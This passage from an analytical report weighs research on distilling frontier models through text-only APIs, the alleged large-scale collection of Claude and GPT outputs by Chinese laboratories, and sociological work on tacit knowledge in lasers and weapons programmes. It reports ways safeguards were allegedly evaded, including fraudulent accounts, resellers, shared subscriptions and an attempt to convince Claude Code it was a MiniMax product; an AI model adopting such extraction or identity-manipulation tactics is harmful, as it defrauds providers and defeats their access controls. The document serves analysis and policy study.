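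All of the corrections came from 15 failed runs. The student completed 35% to 39% of tasks on versions of the websites it had not trained on, so it had learned more than the layout of particular pages. On live websites, it completed fewer than 8% of tasks with every method. The student reached 33.3% when Claude Opus 5 wrote the corrections, but only 26.9% when a smaller open-weight Qwen model wrote them, which was lower than with no corrections.

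### Grading through a text-only API

On-policy distillation in the strict sense is impossible through a text-only API, but it needs very little beyond text. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model that learned from seven specialists, describes using just one number per token. A provider that let customers submit text and see the probability its model assigns to each token would give them enough to use the method.

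*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the probabilities with written grades. For each maths problem, the teacher sees four of its own answers and eight attempts by the student, and writes between four and twelve criteria that separate good attempts from bad ones. It then marks each attempt as passing or failing each criterion, without being told which model wrote the attempt. The attempt's reward is the weighted share of criteria it passes, and reinforcement learning trains the student to earn higher rewards.

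One problem was to find when a certain expression is divisible by 2024. It never is, because it is always odd. Neither of two sample attempts proved this, but one contained sound algebra and the other guessed 337. Under the rubric, the first scored 0.77 and the second 0.23. When the teacher instead gave each attempt an overall score, they received 0.70 and 0.55, which narrowed the gap from 0.54 to 0.15.

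The student was Qwen3-4B, which can either answer directly or reason at length first. Its average scores on four maths competitions were:

| Training | Direct answers | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 53.0% |
| Fine-tuning on answers from an open 30-billion-parameter Qwen model | 17.3% | – |
| The same Qwen model's token probabilities | 32.8% | – |
| The same Qwen model's rubric grades | 45.9% | – |
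| Rubric grades from GPT-5.2 | 49.3% | 59.4% |

With direct answers, rubric grades from the open Qwen model closed 74% of the gap between the student and Qwen, while Qwen's token probabilities closed 42%. Hiding token probabilities is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of teaching.

The gains look less impressive in the last column. The untrained student scored higher when it reasoned first than the student trained on GPT-5.2's grades did without reasoning, so much of the 34-point gain probably reflects ability the student already had. When the student reasoned first both before and after training, the gain was about six points in mathematics and only 1.5 points on GPQA's science questions. Hong and colleagues' main comparisons also lack a student rewarded only for matching the answer key, so it's unclear how much of the gain required a teacher.

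Another text-only method trains a second program to distinguish the student's responses from the teacher's, and rewards the student when the program mistakes its responses for the teacher's. This encourages the student to copy the teacher's style. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method made a 14-billion-parameter student comparable to GPT-5-Chat in conversation, as judged by another GPT model. When Hong and colleagues tried it on mathematics, it raised their student's AIME 2024 score by only about three points with direct answers.

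### The cost of frontier grading at scale

Lambert doubts that Chinese laboratories use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He argues that grading by a model is messy and wouldn't help much, and that using a model like Anthropic's Claude Fable this way would cost too much. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, but Lambert thinks the samples were too few for more than a limited experiment or the first stage of training an internal model.

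The cost depends heavily on the task. Hong and colleagues put the API charges for their method at about $1,500, or about a cent per attempt for some 17,000 problems with eight attempts at each. Attempts at software repair are much longer, and Ma and colleagues trained their specialist model for that field on about 150,000 of them. If each attempt ran to 50,000 tokens and an API charged $10 per million (an assumed price), having a teacher read them all once would cost $75,000. A run a hundred times larger would cost $7.5 million. A large developer could afford that but would have trouble hiding so much traffic from the provider.

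Lambert's other argument, that a frontier grader adds little, has better support. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, grades from the open Qwen model produced about 90% of the gain that grades from GPT-5.2 did. A developer that can run such a model on its own machines has little reason to pay for GPT-5.2 or risk losing access to it. Mathematics and code can often be graded without a model.

The evidence that feedback from frontier models matters is stronger when the student gets only a little of it. In Ishmam and Marino's test, 15 corrected runs raised the student's score by 11 points, and the stronger teachers clearly beat the open one. A developer could also buy a few thousand grades and use them to train its own grader, which could then do most of the grading. A small number of requests is therefore weak evidence that the teaching was unimportant, particularly if the student was far behind.

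### Lasting ability and temporary help

In all of Saha and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's help was in the student's prompt. Some of that help extended to new questions. After the teacher added ten explained examples to the prompt, a LLaMA student's accuracy on other questions rose from 55% to 61.6%, compared with 59% when the examples had no explanations. But the examples help only while they stay in the prompt, like written instructions that an agent consults while working.

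Explanations, grades and corrections give a student lasting abilities when the developer uses them to update the student's weights, as Cetin, Hong, Ishmam and their colleagues did. A developer can also make the benefit of temporary help permanent, as Cursor did with its hints for Composer 2.5.

To tell whether a student has learned from the teacher's text or still needs the text in front of it, an evaluator should test the student before and after training, each time with and without the text. Suppose the original student scores 30% alone and 45% with a page of the teacher's instructions, and the trained student scores 42% alone and 46% with the page. Training has then built about 12 points of the page's original 15-point benefit into the student's weights. If the trained student had scored 31% alone, nearly all of the benefit would still depend on the page.

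The tests without the teacher's text need a fresh session and new questions. The evaluator should also check for help that is easy to overlook, such as saved notes, stored examples, standing instructions in the agent's software, or a tool that sends hard questions to the teacher. An investigator who can use a rival's product only through its website can't rule out such help. With an open-weight model, the investigator can run the weights alone and test what the model can do without it.

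A student can still lose abilities stored in its weights when it is trained further. When Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on internal company documents, its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. With ordinary chat data mixed in, the score fell only to 79%, and on-policy distillation from the original model then raised it to 83%. A developer that keeps a copy of its trained student can restore lost skills this way without going back to the student's first teacher.

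## Judging the reported cases: who taught whom, and how much it helped

In a controlled experiment, researchers know which teacher wrote the training data and how well the student performed beforehand. In the reported cases, nobody outside the accused companies knows either of these things. American providers can see the requests sent to their models, and anyone can test the finished Chinese models, but outsiders can't see whether or how the American models' outputs were used in training. The public evidence is therefore much better on whether Chinese companies collected those outputs than on how much the outputs helped.

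### The accusations

The dispute began shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft claimed that DeepSeek had partly trained it on ChatGPT, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on China accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, Taipei Times (2026) reported. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes a further claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs for distillation.

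Eleven days later, Anthropic published the first detailed counts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated June 10. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much larger figures and added other companies.

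| Published | Company | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | DeepSeek | Not given | 150,000 |
| February 23 | Moonshot | Not given | 3.4 million |
| February 23 | MiniMax | Not given | 13 million |
| June 10 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
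| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| September | Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If the second covers all of May, June and July, both include the 36 days from May 1 to June 5. The total from April 22 to the end of July would then be between 151 million and 180 million exchanges.

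The figures also can't show how fast the practice grew. The June count averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. If traffic was steady until June 5, the September count implies about 2.3 million a day after that. Alibaba may have sent far more requests, or Anthropic may have learned to recognise requests it had missed. The same uncertainty applies to DeepSeek, whose count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its whole count in February.

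The US government has also made accusations. On July 22, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, technology official Kratsios alleged that the company had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 had incorporated Fable's outputs.

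On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It also makes the much stronger claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

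### Tracing requests to a company

Anthropic reports that request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also relied on internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax seems to have been seeking the best available teacher, although a company that used Claude to write software might have switched just as quickly.

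Account records can mislead because many of these requests came through resellers that serve unrelated customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary traffic. According to Anthropic, some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An internet address or payment card may therefore identify the reseller rather than the laboratory. Evidence about named employees is better, but it doesn't show whether they were working for their company's main training programme or running a small experiment.

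The number of requests also doesn't show how many replies a company used as training examples. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but others may have served only to answer the customer. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems and study model designs. Z.ai used most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it over ten days to clean up text it had already collected. All of these uses may still have helped the companies.

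The same records can also understate the teaching. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on other people's conversations with Claude, which it had bought from data vendors. MiniMax ran a reselling business through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Anthropic could not have found a buyer of such transcripts by looking only at who sent the original requests.

Outsiders can't check any of these counts, because the logs are private. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, labels them as allegations from the provider. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has campaigned for the export controls that its findings support. The agencies agree with Anthropic, but they may not have reached that view independently, since American laboratories share evidence with the authorities. Even so,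 the claims are specific, and OpenAI has described similar conduct. Several Chinese developers very likely collected Claude's outputs on a large scale without permission, though the exact counts are less certain.

### Traces in the student

Investigators can also look for signs of the teacher in the finished model. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes this as a signal that Moonshot had trained it on Anthropic's data.

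A model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that it was trained on Claude's outputs. People post their conversations with Claude online, so a model can pick up the name from ordinary web pages or a public dataset. Even if the text did come from Claude, an investigator can't tell from the name how much of it the developer used or whether the developer bought it directly. The answer "I am Claude" may also come from the real Claude, if the company is forwarding its customers' requests there. To rule that out, an investigator should download the weights and run the model on a separate machine.

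The absence of the teacher's name also proves little, because a developer can delete the name from the training data with a simple search. The advisory also reports that MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. If that succeeded, the teacher's text might have contained the student's name.

A more systematic method compares the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then groups similar models into a family tree. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that such comparisons suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. But the essay also mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models might have trained on DeepSeek's outputs, and Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this kind of evidence. Two models can resemble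 each other because one taught the other, because a third taught both, or because both trained on a web full of model-written text.

A student model's weaknesses can also hint at which model taught it. *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that K3 was strangely weak at cybersecurity for a model so good at programming. One proposed explanation is that Moonshot trained it on Fable, which refuses many cybersecurity requests. But the essay also cites a private cybersecurity test in which K3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the weakness is in doubt.

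### Checking the dates

A teacher model can't contribute to a student model that has already been released, so release dates offer a simple check on the accusations. The advisory names twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and eight of the twelve came out after both. These were Claude 3.7 (February 2025), the two Gemini 2.5 previews (spring), Claude Sonnet 4 (May), Grok 4 (July), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (August), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September).

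None of these eight could have taught the original R1 or V3. The August and September models came out after the period the advisory gives for the distillation. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. According to FDD, some developers claimed at the time that the updated R1 had learned from Gemini, which would fit the list. But the advisory describes R1 as a model "released in early 2025", so a reader would naturally assume that the listed models taught the original version.

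The four remaining names are GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini and GPT-4 Nano. The list does not include o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Interconnects recounts that, around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning traces. That accusation may be correct, but the advisory provides no evidence for it. DeepSeek could have used GPT-4o's answers in the original R1 without getting R1's reasoning from them.

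Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, so using it required no fraudulent accounts. Analysts should separate it from Claude and GPT-5, which Moonshot could use only through a provider.

The dates are tighter for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Anthropic disabled access to Fable worldwide for part of that time in response to restrictions the US Commerce Department imposed on June 12, as Freifeld reported. Moonshot has not published K3's training dates, but pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters probably took months, so Fable can't have contributed much to K3's pre-training.

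It could have contributed to the final weeks of post-training. Olmo 3's developers needed about nine days for all of post-training, and a few thousand good traces can noticeably change a strong model. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that a laboratory already running a collection system could have started almost at once.

The two most detailed accounts differ on whether Moonshot extracted data from Fable for K3. The advisory states that it extracted a "significant" amount but gives no figure. Anthropic's description of Moonshot's campaign mentions only Opus, a less powerful Claude model. Its report also says that one distillation case involved its most advanced class of models, and it attributes the attempt on Fable that it describes to Z.ai. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish. There is good public evidence that Moonshot collected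 Opus outputs while it was preparing K3. It is plausible that Moonshot used Fable too, but the public evidence does not prove it.

### How much text the campaigns could have yielded

In February, Lambert used Anthropic's first figures to estimate the volume of text. Moonshot and MiniMax together accounted for 16.4 million exchanges. If each contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the total was 164 billion to 410 billion tokens, which he rounds to 150 billion to 400 billion. Epoch AI used a similar method for MiniMax alone and got 100 billion tokens, from 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each.

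The advisory's wording suggests something much smaller. "Billions of tokens" across "millions" of exchanges would be roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. Phrases this loose could cover hundreds of billions of tokens too, but the gap matters when one compares the haul with known training sets:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 16.4 million exchanges at 25,000 tokens each | 410 billion |
| 16.4 million exchanges at 10,000 tokens each | 164 billion |
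| Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data | About 20 billion |
| 16.4 million exchanges at 1,000 tokens each | 16 billion |
| DeepSeek's data for distilling R1 | About 4 billion |

On Lambert's assumption, the two companies collected 8 to 20 times as much text as Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contains. With the smaller figure, they collected slightly less than the set contains. Even that is at least several times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, so the campaigns could have produced a substantial training set.

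The result depends mostly on what counts as part of an exchange. When a model works as an agent, the software usually sends it the whole job so far at every step. Suppose a job takes 30 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens of new text. The first exchange contains 1,000 tokens and the last contains 30,000, so the average is 15,500, which is within Lambert's range. Together, the exchanges total 465,000 tokens but contain only 30,000 tokens of new text. If all 16.4 million exchanges followed this pattern, they would total about 254 billion tokens but contain only about 16 billion tokens of new text, so Lambert and the agencies could both be right.

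Two other assumptions push the estimate up. One is that the developer kept everything, but developers normally discard failed attempts, duplicates and near-copies of benchmark questions. The other is that every exchange was used to make training data, which the September findings contradict. Applying Lambert's range to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges gives 1.5 trillion to 3.8 trillion tokens, a large fraction of the 5.9 trillion used to pre-train Olmo 3. Alibaba seems unlikely to have used that much text from Claude for fine-tuning.

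The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much they helped. Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure would have a negligible effect on its next model. But at the lengths he assumed, they contained 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, nearly as much as the R1 distillation set. Raoof and colleagues roughly doubled a student's average score on agent tasks with only 100,000 transcripts. Lambert may still have been right, because DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and seems to have used Claude partly for grading and for rewriting politically sensitive answers. However, the July count of 12.1 million exchanges makes any judgement based on DeepSeek's small number of requests out of date.

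### How much computing power distillation could save

Buying a rival's answers is cheap. Even 410 billion tokens would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $10 per million. According to the advisory, Chinese companies cut the cost further by sharing subscriptions among teams. Lambert points out that a company can pay for API requests as it goes, while a large cluster of processors requires a big upfront commitment.

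In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI concluded in an essay that distillation probably narrows a gap of that size several-fold without closing it. A tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold if distillation cut a developer's computing needs by a factor of three, and to twofold if it cut them by a factor of five.

The estimate rests on three rough comparisons. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the students scored as well on GPQA's science questions as models with several times as much pre-training, and as well on MATH as models with orders of magnitude more. Olmo 3 outperformed other open models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe, so the essay treats this saving as an upper limit on distillation's effect. OpenAI's "mini" models are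 probably several times smaller than the originals that taught them, yet do only slightly worse on many tests, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini just 56% of the time.

One of these examples concerns pre-training, another the number of tokens and another the number of parameters, and none converts easily into a company's total computing budget. Most of that budget goes on experiments, according to Epoch AI, and training on a rival's answers doesn't replace all of those. The mini models also had advantages that an API customer lacks, since OpenAI could use their teachers' probabilities and hidden reasoning. The R1 example, however, is closer to the disputed cases than the essay suggests. The essay describes that distillation as using full probabilities, but DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on text alone.

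The "several-fold" estimate is therefore best read as an informed guess about companies that start well behind. It fits the finding by Busbridge and colleagues that a student with little computing power gains the most from a teacher. It probably overstates the benefit for Alibaba, which has a large cloud-computing business. It also wouldn't apply if American companies kept their best models to themselves.

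Anthropic says its researchers found that distillation could greatly improve a student model at programming, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The company has not published the student's starting scores, the number of exchanges or any comparison with a free teacher model. The finding is plausible given the published experiments, but it doesn't show how much any particular Chinese model gained.

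### What the capability gap can show

Chinese models have not steadily caught up as the distillation campaigns grew, though one might expect them to if distillation mattered a great deal. SCSP tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared. By November 2025 it had widened to about 9. Claude Fable 5 later scored 163 and Kimi K3 158, a gap of 5 points. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so the 5-point gap describes the summer of 2026.

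The gap between American and Chinese models was smallest before most of the campaigns that Anthropic has counted. It widened during 2025, when, according to the advisory, several Chinese companies were distilling American models. This weakens the case that distillation is the main cause of convergence. But American companies were also improving their models during 2025, and Chinese models might have fallen further behind without distillation. As SCSP notes, benchmark scores can't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from its developers' own engineering and how much from distillation.

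Mowshowitz's median guess is that K3 was about six months behind the leaders, with four months as the minimum. He also cites estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute that, before K3, open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on narrow cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months a year earlier. He thinks K3 was closer to the leaders in post-training than in pre-training. One would expect this pattern from distillation, because outputs bought through an API are used mostly in post-training, but also from a company with skilled engineers and too few chips.

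Mowshowitz cites preliminary results that put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. This counts against a sudden boost from Fable, but not against a steady contribution from American teacher models, which the trend would already include. K3 still surprised analysts, who had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

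K3 also came top of a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Fable. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that the model challenged the perception that Chinese developers advance simply by learning from American models. A student that beats its supposed teachers must have gained some of its ability elsewhere. But Arena ranks models by users' votes, and Gudibande and colleagues showed that human raters can prefer a student's style without noticing its errors, so the ranking may not show that K3 is more capable. Even if a student does beat its teacher on one test, the teaching may still have been important, since reinforcement learning can build on a teacher's traces.

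### Chinese documents and competing explanations

Chinese records provide evidence that doesn't depend on American companies. For the investigation AsiaOne carried, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show that the use of outputs from American models has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial work, with software to automate the process and specialists to prepare the data.

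In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating teams of programming agents.

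These papers establish that Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models, because the researchers said so. They reveal much less about frontier models. The datasets are modest, many of the students are small, and GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by 2026. Companies also have little reason to publish how they trained their best products. The government documents encourage distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into factories, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

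Officials and developers draw very different conclusions about how much distillation helped. The US official who spoke to Reuters called it the main reason for Chinese progress, and the agencies infer in their advisory, from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work. That inference is weak, since a company may collect outputs on a huge scale simply because they are cheap and help a little. To show dependence, the agencies would need evidence that the models would have been much worse, or released much later, without distillation.

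At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators, who defended it as standard practice. The regulators were open to acting where it amounted to stealing intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. People close to Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor. Their claim is partly credible because DeepSeek and Moonshot have published real technical advances, but these sources have a reason to play down what the companies borrowed.

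Lambert thinks that Claude's outputs could meaningfully improve a student model, but he doubts that they were a crucial factor in Chinese laboratories' post-training. His main reason is that a developer needs to run its own reinforcement learning, and the larger counts published since then don't change that.

Other Western researchers are more sceptical. Florian Brand, an engineer at Prime Intellect, told MarketWatch that the concerns were largely overblown because distillation is only a small part of training. Some argue that losing all access to teacher models would do Chinese companies little harm. A teacher's traces mainly give reinforcement learning a starting point, and a developer can get that starting point by sampling its own model many times and keeping the successes. It could also pay experts to write out solutions, as American laboratories do, and China has plenty of experts.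 On this view, Chinese companies prefer to distil because it is cheaper and quicker.

This argument is good on what Chinese companies could eventually do, but weaker on how quickly they could do it. DeepSeek taught a large base model to solve competition mathematics without using traces, but Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone did almost nothing for a small model that started out unable to do agent tasks. Hiring experts and collecting their work also takes time. If the alternative to distillation is six months of slower work, distillation saves about six months, even though it isn't necessary.

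Ability also moves from Chinese models to American ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese companies chose to publish these weights, so the American developers have permission, which Anthropic never gave Moonshot. Their choice suggests that Chinese models offer something useful that American companies can't get as cheaply at home.

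### What happened when access became harder

The closest thing to a test of the sceptics' argument came in autumn 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not done so by November 26, when Reuters reported the delay (published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

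A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A company would hardly go to this trouble if the teacher's outputs were worthless. But Moonshot's ability to switch suggests that no single American provider was essential.

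The evidence is thin, since it comes from anonymous sources and nobody has published how much of either delay the safeguards caused. GLM-5.5 has about four times as many parameters as the existing model behind GLM-5.4, and projects of that size often run late for other reasons. Meanwhile, Z.ai kept improving its smaller model and released GLM-5.4, which it claims can match models with two or three trillion parameters because of a new design.

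A new US rule on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, in force since November 19, makes the delay harder to interpret. The rule is very unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule that month, but it could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents foreign computing power to train its models, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to that computing power.

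Before the rule took effect, Z.ai still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. The model was running about a month behind that schedule, and the safeguards caused only part of the delay. The delay matters in a field where K3 was about six months behind the leaders, but it is small for companies whose whole strategy supposedly depends on distillation. The effect could grow if Google and Meta also restrict access, or if the companies run out of the American text they have already collected.

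## Judging the danger: tacit knowledge and lost safeguards

Measuring how much a student model gained from its teacher doesn't show how dangerous the student is. A student might answer hard virology questions as well as its teacher while the people using it remain unable to grow a virus. Or it might be no more capable than models anyone could already download, but answer requests that the teacher's provider would have blocked. Since the 1970s, sociologists studying tacit knowledge have examined how much of a dangerous skill can pass through text. Whether a student keeps its teacher's safeguards depends mostly on where those safeguards are.

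### Know-how that passes by contact

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist, introduced the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain in writing. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines the term as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

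Collins, a sociologist, lists five kinds of tacit knowledge. Concealed knowledge consists of tricks of the trade that an expert keeps back, or that a journal has no room for. Mismatched salience means that the expert doesn't realise what the learner needs to be told, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. Ostensive knowledge has to be shown, pointed at or felt. Unrecognised knowledge consists of habits that matter without the expert realising it, and a visitor may pick them up without noticing either. "Uncognized" knowledge consists of abilities that people can't explain at all, such as speaking their native language grammatically, and that they acquire only through long imitation.

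Much of this knowledge does not stay tacit. As scientists learn which details of a technique matter, they write them down, or manufacturers build them into equipment.

### Building the TEA laser

Collins's best-known evidence concerns a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory he calls Origin announced in early 1970. Nobody else had got one to work above about half that pressure, because the electricity tended to jump through the gas in an arc instead of spreading evenly. Origin's "transversely excited atmospheric" (TEA) laser used pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent them across the gas instead of along it to keep the voltage manageable. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

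Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, describes how seven British laboratories, two in government and five in university departments, tried to build their own TEA lasers. He interviewed scientists at all seven, starting in the summer of 1971, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser suited his purpose because it either worked or didn't, which made success easy to judge.

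Most of the British scientists first heard of the laser from a short note in *New Scientist*. A journal article followed in June 1970, and soon about thirteen papers a quarter were citing it. But nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Some early articles did little more than claim priority. A member of Origin told him that articles always prove the result without ever including enough detail for anyone else to repeat it.

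Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff exchanges. Collins counted twelve such links, and in four of them someone spent a long time at the other laboratory. Visitors often went home, built a laser that failed, and had to call or visit again.

The experts could not have solved this by writing a better article, because they didn't know everything that mattered. Only earlier experience allowed a scientist at Origin to realise that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant. Experts also insisted on things that didn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a laboratory that took this seriously found impossible. Another laboratory filed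 its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this problem alone.

Rivalry made learning to build the laser even harder. Some scientists welcomed visitors and answered their questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who didn't know what to ask learned little. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

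Collins studied one new device in about a dozen laboratories, and he acknowledges that the field suited his argument unusually well. Researchers were also starting to write the knowledge down. A later article included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, although one American group that used it began by telephoning its authors.

Tacit knowledge can take a long time to pass on, even through repeated contact. From about 1980, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals ring for an exceptionally long time when struck, but for some 20 years no Western laboratory could match their measurements. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, then hosted a Russian colleague in its laboratory for a week, and still failed. It succeeded in June 1999, after another week's work with him.

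### Nuclear and biological weapons

In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie applies the idea to nuclear weapons, in a study he and Graham Spinardi first published in 1995. The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory in 1942 thought designing an atomic bomb would be fairly simple once they had the nuclear material. The first plan was for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

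MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had simulation programs with up to a million lines of code, but they still relied on judgement built up through years of tests. A newcomer with a relevant physics background took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up.

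The spread of nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and took five years. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed from Western companies, but was short of skilled people and had not built a bomb by 1991.

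These timings overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, because each country also had to produce the nuclear material. The designers also had a motive for stressing their own judgement, since the need for it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. And each new country's first test seems to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that later programmes gained a good deal just from knowing that a bomb was possible. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

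Most of the trouble in real nuclear weapons programmes came from making the parts. An American experiment is often cited as evidence that tacit knowledge matters little, but it produced only a design on paper. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory had three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, design one from unclassified sources.

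For biological weapons, the main study is Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She found that programmes rarely achieved the results their sponsors expected, however much money they spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so experience matters even more than it does with machines. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), Adalja, who works on biological threats, notes that her cases include the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect. He admits that he had never had a satisfying answer when audiences asked why nobody has carried out a large attack if such weapons are easy to make.

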